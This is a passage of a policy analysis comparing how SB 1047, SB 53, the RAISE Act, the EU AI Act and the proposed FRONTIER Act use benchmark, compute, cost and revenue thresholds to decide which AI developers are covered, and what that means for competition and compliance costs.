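- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human
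- other threats of comparable severity

The bill used this list to specify what a covered developer had to guard against, not which models were covered. Its definition of a hazardous capability applied only to models that were already covered.

A trigger based on tests for specific hazards could be better for competition than one based on an overall score. An overall score can bring a cheap general-purpose model under the law because it performs well on average, even if it isn't dangerous. Under hazard tests, a rival that matched the leading models at office work but could not help anyone build a weapon would stay outside the law. If a model could help build a weapon, even a small developer would have a weak claim to lighter treatment.

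Dangerous and useful abilities overlap. Finding a flaw in a program is a normal part of writing software and also the first step in attacking it, so a threshold based on a hacking test might cover many start-ups that sell programming tools. A toxicity test might likewise cover drug designers, who need to predict toxicity to avoid it. Hazard tests also require experts and sometimes material that is unsafe to publish. If every developer has to run them to find out whether it is exempt, companies the law was meant to leave alone will bear much of the cost.

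A cheap preliminary screen can reduce the cost of testing. Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. A company that did not use such data could ignore the lower threshold without running any tests.

Evidence from 2026 gives some support to a general trigger for hacking. Sexton reported in May that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were so effective at cyber offence and defence that the companies had limited access to them. These were general models from two of the largest developers, and a trigger based on overall performance would have covered them. The case for a separate hazard trigger is stronger in biology, where a developer can train a powerful model on data mostly unrelated to language or programming.

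### Gamed, contaminated and outdated scores

Developers normally want high scores, but a legal threshold gives some of them a reason to want lower ones. The rules differ in how much performance a developer has to hide to avoid being covered. If scores are whole numbers, the developer of the generalist in the table can escape an every-benchmark rule by lowering the model's score on its weakest test by two points. Escaping the average takes a total reduction of 11 points, and escaping a per-benchmark trigger takes 14, spread over all four tests. The per-benchmark trigger is therefore the hardest to evade, though it is also the most likely to catch a harmless specialist. Under every rule, there is some protection against cheating because customers look at scores too. If a company advertises an 84 and shows the regulator a 79, the regulator can use the advertised score as evidence against it.

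Contamination can raise a model's score without any gain in ability. Benchmark questions and answers spread across the web, developers train on web text, and the model memorises some of the answers. If one leaked test adds eight points to a model's score on that test, its average over four tests rises by only two, but the eight points may be enough for coverage under a law that can be triggered by a single benchmark. A small developer might become subject to the law because it failed to remove the test from its training data. Secret tests prevent this, but someone has to write them, protect them and run them for every developer near the threshold.

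Greenblatt wanted the performance route removed from SB 1047 because he thought most benchmarks might be easy to game without any increase in general capability. He preferred a plain threshold of 10^26 operations because it was simpler and ensured that covered models were expensive to train. He accepted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be hazardous and not be covered.

Tests also become outdated. As models improve, most of them score close to 100 on an old test, so a bar of 80 covers nearly every developer. The regulator then has to choose a new test and bar, and each replacement changes who is covered. Companies with staff who follow these decisions will have more influence over them than a start-up will.

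A model can get different scores even on a fresh test. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes how developers have improved results through "reasoning", or letting a model do more computation when it answers. The same model might score 76 with less computation and 84 with more. A law with a threshold of 80 would have to specify how much computation and which tools the model may use, or two honest testers could disagree about whether the law covers it.

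### The cost of not knowing in advance

If the duties begin before training, a developer has to guess its future scores. Let p be the chance that the finished model is covered, F the cost of complying from the start, and L the loss if the model turns out to be covered and the developer has not prepared. Ignoring any cost of complying late, it pays to comply early whenever

F < p × L

If F is $2 million and L is $20 million, a developer should comply once its chance of coverage exceeds 10%. Under a per-benchmark trigger with ten independent tests, the weak model described earlier had a 40% chance of coverage. A hundred developers in that position would all pay for compliance, although about 60 of them would be exempt. They would all still pay if the tests had a correlation of 0.8, because the chance of coverage would be 15%, which is above the 10% threshold.

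Under SB 1047, a developer who claimed the limited duty exemption by mistake, but in good faith, did not commit a violation if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the full duties. Having to stop operating the model still made L larger for entrants, because a start-up with one model would have nothing to sell in the meantime, while an established company could go on selling its other models.

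A law could avoid the guesswork by imposing duties only after a test shows that a model has reached the threshold, and then giving the developer a few months to comply. But the developer would not have to protect the model from theft during training, or plan for a dangerous ability before it appears.

### Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Union judges models by their overall capabilities in principle, but in practice it relies mostly on a compute threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies the heaviest duties to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model individually, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

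The European Commission's *Recital 111*, from the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the standard rises as those models improve. The recital also calls for thresholds and benchmarks that strongly predict generality, and for designation to be based on "an overall assessment" of several criteria, so one excellent score is unlikely to be enough for a model to be designated.

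The criteria in Prighter's copy of *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, the kinds of input and output, and benchmark results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use. They also include the model's reach. The annex presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and it also counts individual users. These measures favour entrants, since a start-up with an excellent model and few customers looks less important than an incumbent with the same model.

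The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set an overall threshold for meeting them, and the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A developer below the compute threshold therefore cannot calculate whether the Commission might designate its model. This creates uncertainty for the developer of a cheap model that performs well across many tasks, but it is less burdensome than the uncertainty under SB 1047's clause, where the developer had to judge its own status and risked penalties if it was wrong.

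Narrow models mostly avoid designation because the Act's duties for models apply only to general-purpose ones. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's example of a model that uses enough compute to count as general-purpose but falls outside the rules because it can only transcribe speech. The same reasoning might exempt a dangerous model that worked only on biological data, so in sparing harmless narrow models, the Act gives up much of its control over harmful ones.

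A developer above the compute threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the developer bears the burden of proof and may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the notification deadline as two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A cautious developer will therefore comply while it waits for the decision, even if it expects to win.

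A specialized model would still meet this standard more easily than the April version of SB 1047's exemption. Its developer has to show that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models, and a low general score is good evidence of that. The model does not have to do worse than a reference model on every test.

Caputo doubts that the capability test and the power of designation will do much by themselves, because the Act does not settle which models the EU's AI Office must evaluate and the office has limited staff. He expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a definite answer. He also thinks regulators have probably relied on knowing a few leading companies and watching what they release. Under that approach, a little-known entrant might escape attention for a while, but it would have little basis for predicting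 when regulators would notice it.

Enforcement is recent. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the AI Office would start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2. The scientific panel was at work by November, when Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that its chair and vice-chair were at a meeting of the Act's advisory forum.

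### Proposals for capability triggers and composite indices

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, have pressed for more reliance on capability. In a statement published with the chapter in July 2025 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that the compute threshold would soon cover many models that were not among the most advanced. Among other remedies, they asked the Commission to explore thresholds based on capability and to create a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption. Both would help a mid-sized developer that used a lot of compute without reaching the frontier.

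According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, the Commission's 2025 guidelines call compute an imperfect proxy for capability and leave room for a different approach. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission still had not committed to one.

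In the United States, Sexton wants Congress to allow designation by capability, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not allow this. Sexton's list of seven frontier models includes models from Mistral and DeepSeek alongside those of Google and OpenAI, which suggests that designation could cover challengers even if they trained their models with much less compute.

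A composite index would make such a judgment more predictable. The research group Epoch AI has published one since 2025, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single number. It treats a model's score as the result of the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = S(a × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. S is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when C and D are equal. Epoch estimates C, D and a together from the published scores.

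This lets it compare models that have not taken the same tests. Suppose a is 1 for two tests, with difficulties of 1 and 2. A model that scores 73% on the easier test has an estimated ability of 2, and so does a model that scores 50% on the harder one. When an old test becomes too easy, new ones can replace it on the same scale, which partly solves the problem of outdated benchmarks. One contaminated result among dozens also has little effect on the estimate.

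The index would also have weaknesses as a legal trigger. Epoch re-estimates it as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model doesn't, and a company near the threshold could become covered because someone else published a benchmark result. Scores would also be less certain for a small developer with few published results than for a large one whose models are widely tested. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by using each model's score on a set date and covering only models that are clearly above the threshold.

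The index is also based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. The specialist's score of 95 would count mostly as a deviation from its otherwise poor results. That helps a start-up with an excellent mathematics model, but a legislature worried about biological weapons would still need a separate hazard test.

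## Compute, cost and revenue thresholds

Legislators have mostly based their triggers on quantities that a developer can read from its own records, namely the operations used in training, the price of that compute, and the company's revenue or spending. No AI law yet uses a composite index. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047, describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure. The threshold a legislature chooses also determines which of the leading developers' rivals are exempt.

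### Who is exempt under each law

| Law or bill | Models covered | Developers with the full duties | Developers above the compute line but below the size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute | All developers of such models | Exempt |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Basic duties |
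| RAISE as first passed | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $100 million of compute in total on such models | Exempt |
| RAISE as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Basic duties |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) | All providers of such models | No size test |
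| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months. Very large: above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Basic duties |

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024 almost completely exempted developers below its $100 million threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, only some whistleblower protections would still apply to developers under the bill's dollar thresholds.

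California's SB 53 uses compute and revenue thresholds, with no cost threshold. Under the definitions in Counsel Stack's copy of the law, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and a separate revenue test determines which of them are large. New York's RAISE Act originally used a cost test. As first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) placed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same revenue test as California and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

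Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of large developers. It does remove companies with high computing costs and low revenue from that group. But it also deletes the $100 million cost floor from the definition of a frontier model, so a company that spends $60 million to reach 10^26 operations now has some duties, where it previously had none.

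The duties that apply to every frontier developer are light. As Justine Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, whatever its revenue. A smaller developer's report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Smaller developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only large developers need a safety framework and the summaries of risk assessments that go with it.

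These measures differ more in their penalties than in their duties. SB 53, by Gluck's account, and the amended New York text both allow civil penalties against large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document or report an incident, but not against smaller frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer that breaks its transparency rules, with each day counted as a new violation. A start-up in the Act's lowest tier would therefore have about the same paperwork as in California but a much greater financial risk if it made a mistake.

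### Four developers

Four hypothetical developers illustrate the practical effect. Their figures are invented and based on an assumed cost of $50 million for 10^26 operations. The start-up resembles Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 that announced it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

| | Established laboratory | Start-up without sales | Bank | Small efficient laboratory |
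|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | None | $20 billion | $20 million |
| AI spending over three years | $30 billion | $2 billion | $400 million | $60 million |
| Largest model | 10^27 operations, $500 million | 3 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | 3 × 10^26 operations, $150 million | 3 × 10^25 operations, $15 million |
| SB 1047 | Full | Full | Full | None |
| SB 53 | Full | Basic | Full | None |
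| RAISE as first passed | Full | Full | Full | None |
| RAISE as amended | Full | Basic | Full | None |
| EU AI Act | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| FRONTIER Act | Full, top tier | Basic | Basic | None |

SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE favour the small laboratory and treat the other three alike. The start-up's lack of income does not reduce its obligations, since a company that can buy $150 million of compute can presumably also pay for a safety plan. If compliance costs $2 million, the start-up's burden ratio is 1.3%, compared with 0.4% for the established laboratory.

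Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the start-up faces lighter requirements than the bank, although both trained models of the same size at the same cost. The revenue threshold helps challengers funded by investors, but it burdens wealthy companies outside the AI industry that want to build their own models, because revenue from mortgages counts as much as revenue from AI.

The bank would not count as a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act either, because that category requires meeting both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A start-up could spend $5 billion and stay in the lowest tier if it had almost no revenue.

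The bill does not define "gross revenues," so it is unclear how little a start-up could sell and still fall in the large tier. Capital from investors is not revenue, but interest on it might be. A start-up with $500 million on deposit at 4% earns $20 million a year, or $60 million over 36 months, which exceeds the $50 million threshold. If interest counts, few well-funded start-ups with a billion dollars of AI spending would escape the large tier.

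The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. SB 53 adds together the revenues of companies under direct or indirect common control, so a large company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. The FRONTIER Act mentions only control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. This is almost certainly a drafting error, but it would open the small-developer exemption to subsidiaries of large companies, which need it least.

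Of the thresholds in the table, the EU's best fits the critics' description of a moat. It is the only one that covers the small efficient laboratory, assuming the laboratory offers its model in Europe. Compliance at $2 million would equal 13% of the laboratory's training cost, and 40% for a developer right at the EU threshold, with a $5 million training run. The start-up's duties, by contrast, would matter little until it had something to put on the European market.

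None of the American versions gives the established laboratory lighter duties than any of the other three. The critics' better example is a challenger that has just outgrown the exemption. A company with $1.1 billion of AI spending and $60 million of revenue over 36 months would fall in the large tier under the FRONTIER Act. If compliance costs $2 million a year, the $6 million total is about 0.5% of its AI spending but 10% of its revenue. That would hurt a firm that had to fund itself from sales, but the spending test ensures that every company in the large tier has already raised over a billion dollars and does not have to.

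### Chilson's critique of SB 53

Neil Chilson, who had attacked SB 1047's similar-performance clause, discussed revenue thresholds in *More on SB 53*, published in 2025 before the final votes on the bill. He considered the bill's exemption for smaller firms badly designed, though he granted that there was a practical case for having one. The compliance programmes that SB 53 requires are expensive, and an exemption arguably keeps the law from shielding large developers from competition and encourages newcomers to attempt very large training runs.

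One objection is that a threshold gives companies a reason not to grow past it. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on new obligations all at once. Chilson warned that this could reduce the number of challengers that grow as large as the incumbents.

How much a revenue threshold discourages growth depends on the cost of the duties it triggers. Suppose the threshold is $500 million, the full duties cost $2 million a year more than the basic ones, and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Crossing the threshold then pays once revenue exceeds it by more than $10 million. A company would do better to stop at $500 million than to finish the year at $505 million, but it would do better still at $520 million. An AI developer whose sales double every year would pass through that $10 million range in less than two weeks. The added cost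 would have to be many times higher to hold back a serious challenger, though it would take evidence to establish whether firms in other industries bunch below such thresholds.

SB 53 also delays a large developer's duties by using revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales rise sharply in February doesn't count as large until at least the following January. The FRONTIER Act requires a monthly recalculation but gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

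Chilson objects that the $500 million threshold counts company-wide revenue, so it can reach companies outside the AI industry. He cited a figure of about 9,100 American companies with sales above that level, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them could become a large frontier developer by training one big model, but on his reading, a company that licenses and adapts a model has no duties. The law therefore gives large companies some incentive to buy models instead of building them.

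Chilson did not say who gains from this, but the companies that sell models do, because a bank that might have competed with them remains a customer. The effect is probably tiny. Chilson himself expected companies like this bank to license models anyway because building them is so expensive, and $2 million is unlikely to change a bank's decision about a $150 million project. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations includes only one from outside the technology industry. It belongs to the oil company Aramco, and its training used about a ninth of SB 53's compute threshold.

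Chilson's strongest argument is that if the danger comes from what a model can do, a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up makes it. He thinks the risks are small and the law not worth its cost for firms of any size, so his objection here is that the bill is inconsistent. Someone who takes the risks seriously has more reason to be troubled by this inconsistency. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the dangers of using their models internally, but a start-up that uses its models only internally is exempt from that duty because it sells nothing.

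In findings that Chilson quotes, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The exemption therefore rests on a judgment that, for now, the most capable models come from companies with large revenues and rules for the rest can wait. Revenue also gives some indication of exposure, because a model with many paying customers gives more people the chance to misuse it. This is a reasonable argument for a revenue threshold when the concern is ordinary harms, but a weak one when the concern is a weapon that a single user could build.

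Chilson took the finding to mean that firms should expect the exemption to shrink or vanish. A start-up planning its investments over five years cannot count on being exempt in year four, so the exemption protects it less than the table suggests. But if a legislature waits for evidence of danger before regulating small developers, they get several years of lighter rules while they are new and at their weakest.

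### More models above a fixed line

A fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. Better training methods have the opposite effect because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the highest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 2 × 10^24 a year from now.

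Together, these trends mean that a compute threshold favors inventive rivals over imitative ones. A laboratory that follows the leaders with ordinary methods and more chips will exceed the threshold even if its model is two years behind, while one with a much better method can match the leaders without reaching it.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models trained with an estimated 10^25 operations or more, and 22 others were too close to rule out. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26, and Epoch labels the Claude figure speculative. The 33 models came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, so a count of models overstates how many companies a threshold covers. Still, the twelve included Mistral and Inflection, start-ups whose models the EU threshold would cover but the American one would not.

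Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of such models from trends in investment, chip prices and the spread of compute among developers. Kumar and Manning (2025) made a separate forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

| Forecast | Threshold | Models above it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
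| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^26 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | 10^26 | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | 10^25 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning, each year from 2025 to 2028 | A tenth of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 |

Epoch counts only notable models and ignores variants that share a training run, so regulators could have more models to deal with than it projects. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter had 5 to 15 companies in mind. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 in February 2025, it would reach about 10^28 operations in early 2027. A model at the American threshold would then have used 1% of the compute of the largest run, and a model at a threshold of 10^25 would have used 0.1%.

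A relative threshold would avoid this drift. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run will barely change from year to year. None of the laws in the table uses a relative threshold. The revenue and spending tests have part of the same effect, because a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute will usually have small revenues too. Under SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, most of the forecast growth would therefore come from companies with only basic duties. The EU has no revenue or spending test, so each new model above 10^25 FLOP brings the full set of duties unless its provider wins an exemption.

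### Who may move the thresholds

| Law or bill | Who may change the thresholds | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A state agency, with a board's approval, for compute only | Up or down; dollar amounts followed inflation |
| SB 53 | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down |
| RAISE as amended | The legislature, with advice from a new state office | Up or down |
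| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |

A power to lower a threshold worries small developers most. Under SB 1047, that power would have done them almost no harm, because the agency could not change the $100 million floor. Europe has no such floor, so a lower compute threshold would directly bring smaller firms under the law. New York's office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, but the text does not mention the thresholds. The office could make compliance more expensive without changing who has to comply.

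The FRONTIER Act instructs the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years and to set each one where it best separates developers whose work poses catastrophic risk from those whose work does not. The office must consider advances in algorithms when it does this. Such advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold, as *The Closing Window* argues, but the bill permits only increases. If 10^25 operations became enough to produce a dangerous ability, the office could describe the problem, but Congress would have to lower the threshold.

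A power to raise thresholds can also favour large firms. If the office doubled the top tier's spending threshold from $10 billion to $20 billion, a company that had spent $15 billion would no longer need a government-licensed assessor. Start-ups would gain nothing, and developers above the new threshold would face a rival with lighter duties. Companies between the old and new thresholds have an obvious interest in the change and the money to lobby for it.

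If the bill passes, these federal thresholds would matter more than the state ones. The bill's preemption clause targets SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A bank that trained one large model would then move from full duties to basic ones. The start-up would keep its basic duties but would now risk daily fines.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

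Most companies start with someone else's large model rather than training their own from scratch, so a law needs a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one and who is responsible for it.

The June version of SB 1047 set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text added that the compute must also cost more than $10 million. This made no difference at 2024 prices, but it would have started to exempt some fine-tuners once 3 × 10^25 operations cost less than $10 million, or about $33 million per 10^26 operations.

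The original developer remained responsible for a modified copy if the fine-tuning fell below the threshold. But the bill defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, the cost of which "exceeds" $10 million. Read literally, this excludes fine-tunes that cost $10 million or less, which are the most common kind. The legislature presumably meant to include those and exclude the more expensive ones. The drafting error would have given the original developer only limited protection anyway, because the bill's definition of critical harm also included harm that the covered model itself had materially enabled.

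In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, giving it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to get a comparable model while staying under a compute threshold. The first version of RAISE tried to cover distilled models by treating them as frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million.

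In practice, the clause on distilled models would mostly have applied to the smaller models that leading developers distil from their own large ones, although it appears to target low-cost rivals. The duties in the Act fell only on a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A rival might spend $6 million copying a model that a leader spent $500 million to build, but it would have needed 17 such distilled models to pass that threshold.

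New York dropped its clause on distilled models when it adopted the definitions in California's SB 53. SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A distilled model trained from scratch on another model's answers does not modify the earlier model, so the larger model's compute apparently does not count. This rule is generous to efficient competitors but leaves a sizeable safety gap.

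Adding up compute causes trouble for anyone who modifies a downloaded model. A start-up might take an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with another 10^23. Chilson maintained that SB 53 gives such companies no duties. A commenter on his post asked why the original training run would not count towards the total, since the law says it does. Chilson's reading is better, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up has used only 10^23 operations.

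The FRONTIER Act omits California's wording. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model using enough compute to meet the specification, which includes the original training run. A start-up could argue that light fine-tuning is not "training a frontier model", but a cautious one might conclude that adapting a free model makes it a frontier developer, with incident reports due in 72 hours and daily fines for violations. Restoring the wording would remove the doubt.

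### Do open-weight developers lose most?

Opponents of these laws often say that the heaviest burden falls on developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone can then retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and the original developer may never find out.

SB 1047 best supports the complaint. It required developers to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to describe how their tests accounted for later modifications, including removal of safeguards. The bill's fine-tuning threshold would rarely have shifted this responsibility to someone else. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is less than 10^24, and the threshold was at least 30 times higher.

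An open-weight developer therefore had to be confident that its model would stay safe when anyone could download it, whereas a closed developer could rely partly on controls around the model, such as blocking dangerous requests. A rule like this can raise rivals' costs, but the heavier burden on open-weight developers reflects a higher risk, because controls on a server prevent some misuse and no one can apply them to a downloaded copy. Anyone who calls the rule anti-competitive has to argue that the extra risk from open models is small or that their benefits outweigh it.

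The case is much weaker under SB 53. The law requires a large developer to publish its approach to catastrophic risk and follow it, but sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Chilson's remaining worry was that an anonymous user's changes could trigger the duty to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, exposing the original developer to fines for something it could not control. He proposed adding a sentence to rule this out. That sentence would do no harm, but the duty arises when a developer deploys the modified version, which means making it available to others, so a version that a stranger modified and released would not trigger it for the original developer.

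The FRONTIER Act is less clear on this point. It lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that first sells access to a model and later publishes its weights may need to file a second report. That is a small burden, but the definition of a critical safety incident could be a larger one. It includes "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is hurt, whereas California and New York count loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The phrase presumably refers to a model escaping human direction, not to a developer deliberately giving its model away, but the bill does not specify this.

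The size thresholds also limit how many open-weight developers the laws burden. On Epoch's 2025 list, the best-known open-weight models were Meta's largest Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4, at 1.8 × 10^25. Both came from large companies, and both would have been above the EU threshold but outside every American law in the table. Start-ups that build products on free models are more vulnerable. They have few duties of their own, but if Meta stopped publishing weights because of a law, they would have to buy access from the closed developers they hope to compete with.

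Foreign models might fill part of that gap. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open development, objected that RAISE would give foreign developers outside its scope an edge over developers in New York, because they could still offer their models in the United States. But RAISE applies to models developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever the company is based. The difficulty is enforcement, because New York can fine a foreign company with customers and offices there but has little power over one that posts its weights online from abroad and earns nothing in the state.

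## What compliance costs beside the cost of training

The burden ratios so far use a hypothetical compliance cost of $2 million. Published estimates are few and mostly lower, from about $200,000 to $1.5 million for the first year or the first model. They also omit some costs, and a developer that had to build its testing and security from nothing could easily spend more than $2 million. Whether costs like these affect competition depends on what they are compared with and on how much of the work a developer would have done without the law.

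### What a covered developer pays for

| Item | Main expense | Would a leading laboratory do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Lawyers' and engineers' time, yearly review | Mostly |
| Model reports | Staff time at each release | Mostly |
| Incident reporting | Monitoring, staff on call, short filings | Monitoring yes, filings no |
| Legal advice | Reading several laws, training staff, checking contracts | Partly |
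| Safety testing | Researchers, compute, outside specialists | Yes, though perhaps less of it |
| Security | Engineers, hardware, guards | Yes, to protect its own investment |

In California, a large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased weights and governs its own use of its models. According to the National Law Review, the developer must also review the framework every year, update it within 30 days of a material change, and run an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers.

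Some of the paperwork is light. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an incident report must contain the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Someone could write one in an afternoon. The expense is in detecting the incident, which takes monitoring systems and people who know what to look for.

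Many developers were doing much of this before any law required it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and four had done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites later frameworks from Amazon and Microsoft, and from Cohere, NAVER and G42, which are much smaller than the American leaders. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as holding developers to their existing safety commitments.

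Defenders of these laws use that fact to argue that the laws cost little. It has an awkward side for them, because the cost that matters is the added one:

added cost = cost of what the law requires − cost of what the developer would have done anyway

If a framework costs $200,000 to write, a leading developer that wrote one years ago might pay only $20,000 more for extra legal review under the law, while a newcomer would pay the full $200,000. The same duty then gives the established firm an advantage. The gap is probably smaller in practice, since a newcomer can read a dozen published frameworks and borrow from them. The laws also constrain the leaders, which can no longer quietly drop a promise when a rival ships faster.

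### Rinehart's estimates

Will Rinehart, who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute, has made the only detailed attempt to estimate the hours needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act. He used several leading language models to estimate from the bill's text how long compliance would take a frontier developer (Rinehart 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about half to one and a third of a full-time job, and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

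One of the outputs, from Anthropic's Claude, is public under the title *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* and carries a notice that nobody has verified it. It gives 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 a year after that, and splits them by task:

| Task | First year (hours) | Each later year (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 |
| Records | 200–300 | 100–150 |
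| Publication and filings | 150–200 | 60–80 |
| Outside audit | 300–400 | 200–280 |
| Incident reporting | 100–150 | 50–80 |
| Employee protections | 200–250 | 60–80 |
| Legal work and training | 400–500 | 200–250 |
| Preparation before training, if applicable | 150–200 | 50–75 |
| Sum of the tasks | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 |
| Total the output states | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 |

The hours for the individual tasks do not add up to the stated totals. The difference is only 200 hours in the first year, but for later years the stated total is nearly 50% larger than the sum of the tasks. The upper end of Rinehart's range for later years is therefore based on an addition error.

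The estimate is also out of date because it describes the bill of June 2025. New York later dropped the outside audit, which accounted for 300 to 400 of the first-year hours. The output gave maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster puts the cap in the amended law at $1 million per violation. In other respects the estimate is too low, because the output includes no hours for running safety tests or securing a model's weights, and it counts the developer's time dealing with an auditor but not the auditor's fee.

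A deeper weakness of the method is that a language model has no record of what compliance with a new law required, so it produces a plausible list of tasks with a plausible number for each. Rinehart took the wide spread of answers to mean that the law's costs were unpredictable, but it might only show that the models' answers were guesses.

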